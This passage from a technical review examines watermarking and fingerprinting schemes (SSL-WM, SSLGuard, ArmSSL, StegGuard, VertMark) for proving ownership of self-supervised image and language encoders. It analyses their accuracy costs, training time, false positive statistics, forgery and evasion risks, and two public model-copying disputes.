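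The rotation mark of Dziedzic and colleagues also conflicts with contrastive training. The projection head can reduce this conflict, because the contrastive loss applies to the head's output and not to the embedding, but it evidently doesn't remove it. Jiang and colleagues measured a loss of 14.89 points, far larger than for any other mark here.

That test was probably harsh. ArmSSL lost 1.3 points in the same comparison, matching what Jiang and colleagues measured with a nearest-neighbour classifier. A classifier trained on the embeddings lost only 0.3 points. The nearest-neighbour method gives a new picture the label of the stored pictures with the most similar embeddings, so every difference between embeddings counts, including differences caused by rotation, which a trained classifier could learn to ignore.

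### Two ways to protect ordinary embeddings

SSL-WM keeps the encoder's original self-supervised loss and adds a watermark loss to it. SSLGuard and ArmSSL start from an already trained encoder and add a loss that keeps the new embeddings of ordinary pictures close to the old ones.

The choice matters to anyone who already uses the encoder. The original loss rewards good embeddings, but they need not be the same as before. If the owner trains a marked version from scratch, a classifier built on the unmarked version will probably fail on it, and customers will have to train a new one. Matching avoids most of this, though a high cosine similarity can hide a sizeable shift. For two embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, the distance between them is

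$$\lVert f'(x) - f(x) \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2c}$$

A similarity of 0.99 still leaves a gap of 14% of the embedding's length, and 0.999 leaves 4.5%. A classifier trained afterwards can adapt to much of this. The accuracy figures for all three schemes come from new classifiers trained on the marked encoders, so they apply to new customers and may understate the disruption for existing ones.

Matching also can't bring the shift down to zero. Let $d$ be the distance the weights have moved from the clean encoder. Near $d = 0$ the matching loss grows roughly as $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa d^2$, where $\kappa$ sets how steep it is, while the mark's loss falls at some rate $g$. If the mark's loss has weight $\alpha$, training settles where the two effects balance:

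$$\kappa d = \alpha g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{\alpha g}{\kappa}$$

Reducing $\alpha$ keeps the encoder closer to the original but weakens the mark.

Matching also protects accuracy best on the kind of picture used for it. Cong and colleagues matched on STL-10 pictures, although their encoders had learned from ImageNet. The marked MoCo v2 encoder lost 0.1 points of accuracy on STL-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, which fits the explanation. But the same encoder gained 1.6 points on handwritten digits, so some of the variation is probably chance.

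### The measured changes

The table compares marked and clean encoders in percentage points. Each mean is an average over the downstream tasks, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Mark and encoder | Results | Mean change | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSLGuard, MoCo v2 | 4 | −0.1 | −1.1 | +1.6 |
| SSL-WM, SimCLR | 4 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| SSL-WM, MoCo v2 | 4 | −1.3 | −2.5 | −0.4 |
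| SSL-WM, BYOL | 4 | +4.2 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| SSL-WM, CLIP | 3 | −1.0 | −3.3 | +2.5 |
| SSL-WM, BiGAN | 4 | −3.5 | −5.7 | −2.2 |
| SSL-WM, BERT | 3 | −0.7 | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| ArmSSL, CIFAR-10 encoders | 16 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| ArmSSL, Imagenette encoders | 8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | +12.6 |
| ArmSSL, ImageNet encoders | 18 | −1.1 | −2.3 | −0.1 |

SSLGuard lowered accuracy only slightly. The SimCLR encoder lost at most 0.9 points on any task. Even after Cong and colleagues embedded a second mark on top of the first, the gains and losses across three encoders and four tasks cancelled out, and the largest loss was 2.7 points. The tasks were fairly easy, though. All four have ten classes, and two of them involve classifying handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

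Lv and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 0.41 points for SSL-WM. Their arithmetic is right, but the BYOL encoder, which improved on every task after marking, lowers the average loss. Without it the average loss is 1.45 points. The median loss over all 22 results, which a few large gains hardly affect, is 0.64 points.

Lv and colleagues suspect that the mark's loss acted as random noise and helped BYOL out of a poor solution. There may be a simpler explanation, because Jiang and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder, a ResNet-18 with BYOL on CIFAR-10:

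| BYOL encoder | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Traffic signs | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, Lv and colleagues | 83.24% | 55.49% | 75.54% | 64.31% |
| Marked with SSL-WM | 87.23% | 58.54% | 79.86% | 69.93% |
| Clean, Jiang and colleagues | 86.52% | 57.21% | 79.86% | 70.13% |

The marked encoder performs about as well as the other group's clean one, so the clean encoder it was compared with may just have come from a weak training run. The marked encoder also took twice as long to train, and if some of that time went on extra passes through the data, those would have improved it too.

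Chance affects all of SSL-WM's comparisons on encoders trained from scratch, because the clean and marked versions come from separate training runs. When Jiang and colleagues retrained a clean encoder with the same data and settings, its nearest-neighbour accuracy differed from the original's by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet gap is surprisingly large, but even the CIFAR-10 gap exceeds most of the losses attributed to SSL-WM. Chance affects the comparisons for SSLGuard and ArmSSL less, because both methods change an existing encoder.

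Encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and marked with ArmSSL lost an average of 0.25 to 0.60 points of accuracy, depending on the self-supervised method. ImageNet encoders lost 1.13 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10's small, simple images leave a network with spare capacity, whereas ImageNet needs finer features that a mark can more easily disturb.

The Imagenette encoders complicate this explanation. Their average accuracy loss is zero only because one of them went from 51.37% to 63.93% on house numbers after marking. A loss function that keeps embeddings where they were gives no reason to expect such a gain, and the BYOL encoder lost 3.2 points on the same task, so the classifier for the unmarked encoder probably trained badly. The other seven results average a 1.8-point loss, the highest of the three groups, although Imagenette has only ten classes and fewer than 10,000 training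 pictures. Picture resolution may matter more than the number of classes.

Jiang and colleagues also say that marked encoders beat clean ones after full fine-tuning. But they compare a fine-tuned marked encoder with a frozen clean one, so the gain probably comes from fine-tuning.

### What classification accuracy leaves out

The tests of all three schemes measured usefulness by classification, but people also use encoders to search, to locate objects, and to make decisions that depend on a classifier's confidence.

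Image search ranks stored pictures by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. This is close to nearest-neighbour classification, where ArmSSL reduced accuracy more than it did with a trained classifier. Accuracy fell by 1.28 points instead of 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and by 2.19 instead of 0.86 on Imagenette, though by only 0.25 on ImageNet. The mark would therefore probably affect a search service more than a firm that trains its own classifier.

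Object detection and segmentation need to know where things are in a picture. A ResNet-50 computes features at 49 positions in a standard-sized picture, and the embedding is their average:

$$h = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{p=1}^{49} h_p$$

The matching loss applies only to $h$, so the features at individual positions can change while their average stays the same. Such changes would harm an object detector without affecting a classifier. Matching the features at every position might prevent this, but it would restrict the mark further.

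Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. The matching losses use cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, so they allow the length to change. In a two-class linear classifier, a gap of 2 between the scores gives a confidence of 88%. Doubling the embedding's length doubles the gap and raises the confidence to 98% without changing the answer. A classifier trained afterwards can correct for a uniform change in length, but not easily for one that varies from picture to picture.

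Average accuracy can also hide a large loss in one category. If a mark cut accuracy on stop signs by 20 points and did not affect accuracy on the other 42 types of sign, the average over classes would fall by less than half a point.

Honest customers also take on a security risk. A 2024 survey by Jiang and colleagues lists new security risks among the drawbacks of watermarking. With SSL-WM, anyone who learned the trigger could add it to pictures of almost any road sign and make the camera firm's classifier give the same answer each time. Measuring accuracy on ordinary pictures would not reveal this weakness.

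### Auto-encoders and other generative encoders

The same survey lists SSLGuard and SSL-WM as methods for "watermarking auto-encoders", a label that fits them loosely. SSLGuard was tested only on contrastive encoders, and its decoder detects a secret vector instead of reconstructing the image. HufuNet, an earlier scheme by Lv and others, uses an auto-encoder as the mark. The owner hides the encoder's weights inside another model and keeps the decoder as the key, so checking a suspect model requires access to its weights.

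Among the image encoders marked with SSL-WM, only BiGAN was trained generatively. Its generator turns random vectors into pictures, while a third network learns to distinguish the encoder's picture–vector pairs from the generator's. BiGAN doesn't rebuild each picture pixel by pixel, so it isn't strictly an auto-encoder.

SSL-WM reduced accuracy most in BiGAN, which lost between 2.2 and 5.7 points on each of the four tasks. The largest drop was on traffic signs, where the clean BiGAN encoder was the most accurate of all the encoders at 95.75%. Marking lowered this to 90.05%, more than doubling the share of misread signs. One encoder is too little evidence that generative training in general causes larger losses, and BERT, another generative encoder, lost much less.

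Nobody seems to have published a watermark for a masked image auto-encoder like the one by Kaiming He and colleagues. SSL-WM's loss could in principle be added to the loss for rebuilding hidden patches, but training hides 75% of the patches at random, so a trigger that fits in one patch would be visible only a quarter of the time. The owner could avoid this by computing the mark's loss on whole pictures, though the effect on accuracy is unknown. The closest test is ArmSSL on DINOv2, which learns partly by predicting the features of hidden patches. Jiang and colleagues report p-values for that model but no accuracies.

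### Language encoders

SSL-WM's results on BERT are a useful check because Lv and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT's weights for each task. Accuracy fell by 1.53 points for judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 0.52 for spotting paraphrases, and rose by 0.05 for rating film reviews. The paraphrase test has only 1,725 sentence pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, and the 0.52 loss could easily be chance.

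PLMmark, which is designed specifically for text, derives its trigger words from the owner's digital signature. According to *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024), a contrastive loss then pushes the model's output for text with those words away from its output for clean text, while leaving the clean output alone. This resembles the image mark of Wu and colleagues.

*Task-Agnostic Language Model Watermarking via High Entropy Passthrough Layers* (2024) protects accuracy by adding new layers to a finished model. The layers are trained to return their input unchanged on ordinary text, by minimising the squared distance between their input and output. When the text contains the owner's secret key, they instead make every word in the vocabulary equally likely, and the owner checks for that unusually high entropy. A thief who finds the layers can't simply delete them, because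 that severely damages the model.

A still cheaper approach needs no training. *Protecting Copyright of Medical Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) introduced a mark of this kind for medical models, because earlier marks could be read only in text classification. Medical models are also used to find the names of drugs and diseases, to work out how they are related and to answer questions. Cheng, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *VertMark*, cover medicine, finance and law, and include models that generate text. They work on the word-embedding layer, a table that holds one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). The owner picks a rare token $t$ and a common one $r$, such as "fever", and overwrites the rare token's vector:

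$$e_t \leftarrow a\, e_r + \text{noise}$$

Here $a$ is a scaling factor. The model now treats the rare token much like "fever". To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the same sentences with each token in turn and tests whether the answers agree.

Only the rare tokens lose their meaning, so accuracy should fall very little. Cheng and colleagues choose tokens that each make up between 0.001% and 0.01% of the text in the field, so ten of them would account for at most one token in a thousand. They report a negligible effect on performance. They say PLMmark and the passthrough layers also preserve performance but are slow to embed, whereas VertMark takes a few seconds.

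### Computing time

Lv and colleagues put the extra training time for SSL-WM at 22.81%, a figure that hides large differences between encoders:

| Encoder | Clean training, minutes | Training with the mark, minutes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 603 | 1,072 | 78% |
| MoCo v2 | 505 | 717 | 42% |
| BYOL | 919 | 1,833 | 99% |
| BiGAN | 6,700 | 6,732 | 0.5% |
| CLIP | already trained | 318 | – |
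| BERT | already trained | 46 | – |

The 22.81% is the total extra time, 1,991 minutes, divided by the 8,727 minutes of clean training. BiGAN accounts for 77% of the clean training time and almost none of the extra time, which lowers the figure. The 364 minutes spent marking CLIP and BERT raise it slightly, because the clean total doesn't include either model's original training. For the three contrastive encoders together, the increase is 79%.

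A few extra hours don't matter for encoders this small, but the same percentage increase would matter for a large model trained from scratch with the mark. OpenAI trained CLIP for 432 hours on 592 graphics processors, so a 79% increase would take about 200,000 more processor-hours. Marking a finished encoder avoids this. Lv and colleagues marked a released ResNet-50 version of CLIP in a little over five hours.

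Cong and colleagues report that marking an encoder with SSLGuard takes between 8% and 29% as long as pre-training it. These percentages overstate the share of computing used, because marking ran on one processor and pre-training on 8 to 32. At their cloud price of $2.934 an hour, marking cost between $31 and $51 per encoder, or 0.5% to 2.7% of the price of pre-training. ArmSSL's marking took between 4.07% and 7.66% of total training time. Checking a suspect model takes seconds with any of these schemes, and at most 58 seconds with SSL-WM.

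The cost of marking matters more to an owner who wants a different mark in each customer's copy, to trace which copy leaked. Marking a hundred copies with SSLGuard would cost roughly $3,000 to $5,000, close to the $5,714 it cost to train the BYOL encoder. The passthrough layers suit this use better because they are separate from pre-training, and VertMark could mark a hundred language models in minutes.

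## What a positive test proves: false positives, forged marks and real disputes

Suppose an owner tests the camera firm's sign reader and gets a positive result. To accuse the firm of theft, the owner has to establish three things: that the sign reader responds to the trigger, that it responds because it contains a copy of the watermarked encoder, and that the encoder belongs to the owner. The firm can dispute any of them. Most published experiments test only the first, and they usually report the result as a p-value, which is easy to misread.

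### A tiny p-value is not an error rate

ArmSSL's p-values shrink as the owner sends more pairs of pictures, although the mark stays the same. On a classifier of house numbers, Jiang and colleagues got 0.011 with 20 pairs and about $10^{-36}$ with 500. The statistic of their t-test splits into two factors:

$$t = \delta \sqrt{n}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\bar{d} - \tau}{s_d}$$

Here $\delta$ is how far the average change in confidence $\bar{d}$ exceeds the allowance $\tau$, in standard deviations. It describes the mark, whereas $n$ only describes how many pictures the owner sent. Working backwards from the published p-values gives:

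| Pairs of pictures | p-value | $t$ | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.011 | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| 50 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 5.1 | 0.73 |
| 100 | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 7.0 | 0.70 |
| 200 | $7 \times 10^{-18}$ | 9.4 | 0.66 |
| 500 | $1 \times 10^{-36}$ | 13.7 | 0.61 |

So the strength of the mark barely varies, while the p-value falls by 34 orders of magnitude.

The p-value is the chance that an unlucky draw of pictures would give such a large result if the average change in this one classifier were no bigger than the allowance. A false positive rate concerns a draw of innocent encoders instead. Let $D$ be the true average change in an innocent classifier picked at random. With enough pairs, the test flags every classifier for which $D$ is above $\tau$, so the false positive rate approaches

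$$\Pr(D > \tau)$$

Sending more pictures can't reduce this. Suppose an innocent classifier's confidence changes by 0.16 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the test allows a change of 0.15. With 200 pairs, the p-value would typically be about 0.08, and the classifier would pass. With 5,000 pairs, it would be about $10^{-12}$, and the owner would have what looks like overwhelming evidence against an innocent firm.

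Unmarked classifiers can come fairly close to the allowance. Jiang and colleagues report p-values between 0.98 and 1.00 for theirs, but their results include a 0.89, for an Imagenette encoder reused on CIFAR-10. With their usual 200 pairs, that means $t$ was about $-1.2$, so the average drop in confidence was only 0.09 standard deviations below the allowance of 0.15. A change in probability lies between $-1$ and 1, so its standard deviation can't be much above 1, and the trigger must have lowered confidence by at least 0.06 on average. The allowance was large enough to clear this classifier, but nobody knows how other unmarked classifiers would score.

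### What 64 innocent encoders can show

The direct way to estimate a false positive rate is to test many innocent encoders. Jiang and colleagues tested 64 and flagged none. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of no false positives in 64 independent tests is $(1-f)^{64}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-f)^{64} = 0.05, \qquad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/64} \approx 0.046$$

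A false-positive rate of 4.6% is therefore still compatible with a perfect score. To rule out a rate above 1%, the researchers would need to test 299 innocent encoders without a mistake, and for 0.1% they would need 2,995. Other schemes have been tested on far fewer encoders. SSL-WM's 22 clean results come from only six encoders, so its rate could be as high as 39%. RandMark was tested on two independent encoders, so its rate could be as high as 78%. The true rates may be far lower than these upper limits.

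The 4.6% applies only to encoders like the 64 tested, which all used SimCLR and had the same architecture as the owner's encoder. They differed from it in training data, training settings, both or neither. Those trained separately on the same data with the same settings are a good test, because they are the innocent encoders most like the owner's. Their average p-values were 0.99 or 1.00. But a firm that had trained a different architecture by a different method could fairly say that nobody had checked encoders like its own.

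The number of suspects also affects how much a positive result proves. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 products, five of which contain the encoder. With a false positive rate of 4.6%, the test would flag all five copies and about 46 innocent products, so roughly nine in ten accusations would be wrong. With a rate of 0.1%, it would flag about one innocent product. A positive result is much stronger evidence against the camera firm if the owner already had a reason to suspect it, such as a former employee's account, than if the owner found the firm by scanning the market.

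### The threshold in SSL-WM

SSL-WM flags a model when its outlier index is above 3, a threshold that Lv and colleagues justify by the normal distribution. They say that a model above the threshold has a 99.7% to 100% probability of being watermarked, but under their assumption the threshold only limits how often an unmarked model would score that high. The probability that a high-scoring model is marked also depends on how many suspects are copies, as in the example of the 1,000 products.

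Their own clean models don't fit the assumption well either. The 22 clean indices run from $-3.92$ to 1.22, and two of them are below $-3.5$. If the indices were independent and followed a standard normal distribution, about six batches of 22 in a million would have two values that low. Neither would cause a false positive, since a negative index means the triggered pictures got more varied answers than the clean ones. Still, they suggest that the index varies more between innocent models than the threshold allows for, and the weakest marked model scored only 3.67.

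Jiang and colleagues' results for SSL-WM look worse, because clean models scored as high as 4.53, which is above the threshold, but the two groups may not have computed the same thing. Jiang's group calls its measure the median absolute deviation and gives no formula. The measure is probably the same, because Lv's group uses that name as the column heading for its outlier index and the scores for marked models are of similar size. However, all of the clean scores from Jiang's group are positive, from 1.72 to 4.53, whereas 16 of the 22 from Lv's group are negative. If Jiang's group dropped the minus signs, the 4.53 could be a harmless $-4.53$. Otherwise, SSL-WM's test wrongly flagged at least one clean model.

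### Testing the trigger against other triggers

An owner can get a real error rate without knowing anything about how innocent encoders behave, provided that the trigger was drawn at random. The owner draws $K$ more triggers in the same way, runs the same test on the suspect with each, and compares the results. With $T_0$ for the score of the real trigger and $T_k$ for the others,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : T_k \geq T_0\}}{K + 1}$$

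If the suspect model has no connection with the owner's encoder, the real trigger is one of $K+1$ random patterns, each equally likely to score highest. With 99 extra triggers ($K = 99$), a rule that flags a model only when the real trigger outscores all the others has at most a 1% chance of flagging an innocent model. This bound holds however the innocent model was trained, because the randomness comes from the owner's draw of triggers. It holds even for a classifier that reacts to every strange patch, since it would react to the extra triggers too.

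Comparing the real trigger with 99 random ones takes many more queries. SSL-WM's test uses 1,290 triggered pictures for a sign reader, so the 99 extra triggers would need about 128,000 more pictures, and the camera firm might notice. An owner could use fewer pictures per trigger, since a strong mark doesn't need 1,290. The comparison also fails if the owner optimised the trigger, as SSLGuard does, because the real trigger then wasn't chosen at random like the others.

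### Did it come from the encoder or from the data?

A trigger that passes such a test is good evidence of copying, because an unrelated firm could not have trained its network to respond to a secret pattern. With a fingerprint, the owner must instead show that an independent developer could not have arrived at the same traits.

The dataset inference method of Dziedzic and colleagues can't distinguish a copy of the owner's encoder from an encoder trained directly on the owner's data. This may not matter if the data is private, because copying the encoder and using the data would both be wrong. But many encoders were trained on ImageNet, and a rival's encoder trained independently on ImageNet would show the same traces.

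The test can also give a false positive when the owner's photographs resemble each other more than they resemble the comparison set. Suppose the owner's photographs come from German dashboard cameras and the comparison set from French ones. Once the arbitrator has fitted the statistical model to some of the German pictures, the remaining German pictures will fit it better than the French ones with almost any encoder, even one trained on neither set. Dziedzic and colleagues, who suggest law enforcement as the arbitrator, therefore require a comparison set from the same distribution as the owner's data. In practice, two collections of photographs seldom match in every respect, and with enough pictures a t-test will detect small differences. This may partly explain the false positives on similar data that Jiang and colleagues report from work by Shao's group.

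A later method has a partial remedy. Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models*, ask only whether somebody trained an encoder on a given dataset. They explicitly include the hard innocent case, a suspect trained on data that closely resemble the protected set but don't overlap with it. Their method exploits a side effect of contrastive training: two crops of a picture get more similar embeddings if the encoder saw that picture in training. Let $S$ be the average similarity between crops of the same picture in the protected dataset, and $\hat{S}$ the same average for private pictures that the suspect can't have seen. The gap is

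$$g = S - \hat{S}$$

The method also measures how much the similarity between two different pictures changes when both are cropped again. This change should be smaller for pictures seen in training.

A large gap alone would prove little, because the protected pictures might be easier. Xie and colleagues therefore train a shadow encoder without the protected dataset, measure its gap on the same pictures, and test whether the suspect's is larger. If the protected pictures are easier for every encoder, the shadow encoder will have a gap too, and the comparison roughly cancels this effect. The basic test in dataset inference has no such control. The newer method also takes less computation, using about 0.1% of ImageNet's training pictures, whereas dataset inference has to process the whole training set. However, the newer method can't show who owns an encoder. Jiang and colleagues point out that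 the gap appears in every model trained on the protected dataset, so two honest users of the same data would both test positive.

### Secrets sent through the encoder

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *StegGuard*, built a fingerprint that doesn't depend on the training data. They place the owner's encoder, with its weights frozen, between two small networks. The first hides a random string of 64 bits in a picture, changing it as little as possible, and the second tries to read the string back from the embedding. They train the two networks together by lowering

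$$L = L_{\text{image}} + 0.7\, L_{\text{secret}}$$

where $L_{\text{image}}$ is the mean squared change to the pixels and $L_{\text{secret}}$ the mean squared error in the recovered bits. The pair of networks is the fingerprint. To test a suspect, the owner sends it pictures with fresh random secrets and counts the wrong bits. A copy should treat the hidden signal much as the original does. With an unrelated encoder the second network is guessing, and about half the bits come out wrong.

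The innocent encoders in this experiment were more varied than the ones used for ArmSSL. Some differed from the owner's in architecture, training data or self-supervised method, and others in a single setting, such as the batch size or the learning rate. All of them gave error rates of around 50%. Ren and colleagues also compared StegGuard with dataset inference on three encoders, one of them a masked auto-encoder:

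| Suspect | StegGuard, p-value | Dataset inference, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Copies made by extraction | $10^{-14}$ to $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-4}$ |
| Independent encoders | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.51 to 0.90 |

Both methods separated the two groups in this comparison. The main statistical test used only 20 independent encoders, so even a perfect score would not rule out a false positive rate of 14%.

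Changing one training setting is enough to raise the error rate to 50%. This is probably because the second network learns which numbers in the embedding carry the signal, and two networks trained separately arrange their numbers differently. That protects innocent developers, but it also means a thief can easily evade the test by rearranging the numbers before returning them. StegGuard survived when Ren and colleagues shuffled only 5% of each embedding, but a thief could shuffle all of it without any drawback. StegGuard also needs embeddings, so it doesn't work against the sign reader.

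### Undoing rotation, scaling and translation

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection*, considered a more general disguise. The thief replaces each embedding $p$ by

$$p' = \alpha R p + d$$

Here $R$ is a rotation, $\alpha$ a scaling factor and $d$ a fixed shift, all the same for every input. Distances between embeddings keep their proportions, so a customer's classifier can adapt. In the experiments, the disguise lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points.

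Rotating, scaling and shifting a stolen encoder's embeddings together defeats any test that expects particular numbers in particular places, including the inverse matrix in WET. Tests that compare the suspect's embeddings with each other are more robust, because rotation and scaling leave the cosine between two embeddings unchanged. The version of EmbMarker in which the owner has the suspect encoder embed a secret text should therefore survive both. A shift can still defeat such tests. Suppose two embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles, as ArmSSL's pairs should be. Adding to both a vector of length 10 at right angles to each raises their cosine from 0 to $100/101$, or 0.99, which hides the watermark. The owner could probably undo the shift by subtracting the suspect's average embedding from each embedding before running the test.

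Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the disguise and reverse it. They send the same $N$ inputs to the suspect and the owner's model, which gives two clouds of points, $p_1, \dots, p_N$ and $q_1, \dots, q_N$. They fit a sphere to the suspect's cloud to find the scale, and use a standard matrix decomposition to find the rotation and shift that best align the clouds. The score is the average squared distance that remains:

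$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \alpha_e R_e p_i + d_e - q_i \rVert^2$$

where $\alpha_e$, $R_e$ and $d_e$ are the estimates. A low score suggests a copy. To judge how low is low enough, they also measure the distance from the aligned suspect to three comparison models, and use a t-test to check whether $s$ differs from the average of the three. They treat a p-value of 0.001 or less as proof.

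The alignment works well. For copies of an image encoder and of OpenAI's text-embedding service, $s$ was practically the same with and without the disguise. But the test needs many queries. For the text embeddings, which have 1,536 numbers each, the method failed with 1,000 texts but worked on most datasets with 2,000.

The case for calling a match proof is much weaker. With three comparison models the t-test has only two degrees of freedom, and the p-value is then

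$$p = 1 - \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + 2}} \approx \frac{1}{t^2}$$

so it takes a $t$ of about 32 to reach 0.001. For the copy made with SST-2, the film reviews, $t$ was between 23 and 25 in every main test, which gives a p-value of 0.0016 to 0.0019. The paper prints these as 0.001 and counts them as successes, but they miss its own threshold.

A more serious problem is that the alignment favours the owner. The method chooses the rotation and shift that bring the suspect as close as possible to the owner's model, then reuses them to measure the distance to the comparison models. Almost any encoder would probably end up closer to the model it was fitted to. For text embeddings the rotation has nearly 1.2 million adjustable values, which gives the method a lot of freedom to find a close fit. Zhang and colleagues also made the comparison models from the owner's own model, by further training or by adding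 a small extra network. Every suspect they tested was a stolen copy, so the experiments don't show whether the method would clear an independently trained encoder.

Making an ownership test ignore rotation may make false positives more likely, and better statistics won't remove this trade-off. StegGuard can tell independently trained encoders apart largely because they arrange the numbers in their embeddings differently. A test that ignores rotation, so that a thief can't evade it by rotating the embeddings, discards that difference. It can then compare only the positions of embeddings relative to one another. These may well be similar in two good encoders trained on similar data, since both should place dogs near other dogs and away from lorries.

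### Forging a mark

A thief can also claim ownership by forging a trigger. Lv and colleagues tested this on the watermark of Wu and colleagues, which makes a classifier mislabel pictures that contain the owner's trigger. They used gradient descent to search for a universal adversarial patch, a small pattern that makes a network misjudge almost any picture. Downstream classifiers got 92.32% of pictures wrong with the forged patch and 89.01% with the true trigger. The thief would therefore have had slightly better evidence of ownership than the owner, without changing any weights.

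They suggest two replies, which they argue for but don't test. One is to derive the trigger from the owner's identity:

$$wm = \mathrm{Hash}(\text{info}, \text{key})$$

A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random. A thief who has found a working patch would need a name and a key that hash to it, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find them. If the thief chooses the name and key first, the resulting patch is a random pattern, which the encoder should ignore.

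How well this works depends on the number of possible triggers. In the comparison with SSLGuard, the trigger covered 1.56% of the picture. On a 32-by-32 picture that is 16 pixels, or 384 bits of colour, far too many to guess. SSL-WM's text trigger was "bbb", one of only 17,576 strings of three lower-case letters. If the owner had derived it from a hash, a thief would need only a fraction of a second to find a name and key that give the same string, so text triggers would have to be much longer.

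Even a long trigger is less safe than its length suggests, because encoders also respond to patterns that resemble it. If a share $\rho$ of random patterns gets a strong enough response, a thief needs about $1/\rho$ attempts, which can all be made on a private copy of the encoder. An owner could estimate $\rho$ before release by trying a few million random patterns. Testing the real trigger against other random ones, as described above, would have the same weakness if the claimant could pick the key after seeing the suspect model.

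Registering the hash of the trigger and of the encoder's weights before release closes that gap, and settles a dispute between two people who claim the same encoder. It gives less protection to an innocent third party. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that a dishonest accuser can prepare adversarial examples that also work on models the accuser has never had. Their false claims succeeded against several kinds of ownership test, and against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. Registering the examples early would make such a claim look more credible. Also requiring the trigger to be derived from a hash would help, because the accuser could then only search through random patterns, not optimise one.

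The other reply from Lv and colleagues is to compare which models contain which marks. A thief who trains a new mark into the stolen encoder ends up with both marks, while the owner can produce a copy with only one. This is sound for that kind of thief, but there are others:

| What the thief does | The owner's copy responds to | The thief's copy responds to | Does the comparison settle ownership? |
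|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a new mark into the stolen encoder | The owner's trigger | Both triggers | Yes, the owner's copy came first |
| Searches for a pattern that already works | Both triggers | Both triggers | No |
| Removes the owner's mark, then adds a new one | The owner's trigger | The thief's trigger | No |

Lv and colleagues discount the last case because Neural Cleanse and ABS couldn't reconstruct their trigger, but DECREE later came close to doing so. The hash is a stronger defense here because a thief who recovers the trigger with DECREE still can't produce the name and key behind it.

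A fingerprint can't settle who owns an encoder because, as Lv and colleagues object, a thief can run the same fingerprinting method as the owner. StegGuard makes this easy because it trains its two networks around a finished encoder, which stays unchanged. Anyone with the weights could train another pair and present it as proof. SSLGuard may have a similar weakness, because its key includes a trained decoder. A dishonest accuser with access to an independently trained encoder could train a decoder that turns the encoder's embeddings of chosen pictures into a chosen vector, without putting any mark in the encoder.

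Whoever trained an encoder has a training history that a thief lacks. In proof of learning, the developer saves intermediate versions of the weights, and a verifier repeats some of the steps between them. Dziedzic and colleagues note that this would work for self-supervised encoders but takes more computation than their own test. A related scheme asks the developer to hand over the training data, code and saved versions, which Xie and colleagues think a suspect with a valuable model would rarely agree to do. An owner making an accusation has more reason to cooperate, so training records seem better suited to proving one's own claim than to investigating someone else's model.

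### Two disputes over copied models

Two public disputes give an idea of which evidence persuades people. Neither concerned a bare encoder, and neither accusation relied on a planted trigger.

In 2024 three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about pictures. Other developers noticed that its code and configuration closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The MiniCPM team then showed that Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese characters from a collection of bamboo slips, although the team had scanned and labelled the training pictures itself and had not published them. The two models also made the same mistakes. The two students apologised, and the Llama3-V team withdrew the model.

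The bamboo slips worked as an unplanned trigger. A rival could hardly have learned to read them without the private pictures, so there was no need to estimate a false positive rate, and MiniCPM's earlier release showed which model came first. An encoder's owner could prepare a similar test by including a small set of unusual, unpublished pictures in the training data. To use it on a suspect sign classifier, though, the owner would need the model's embeddings, because sign labels alone can't show whether it can tell ancient characters apart.

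The other dispute began in July 2025, when an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, both language models with published weights. The group measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' profiles. It took this as a sign that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had trained the model on top of another company's. A reply from the Pangu side objected that the same measure gives high correlations between other models with no known connection. If that is right, the 0.927 correlation is very weak evidence of copying, because a score is useful evidence only when unrelated models rarely reach it.
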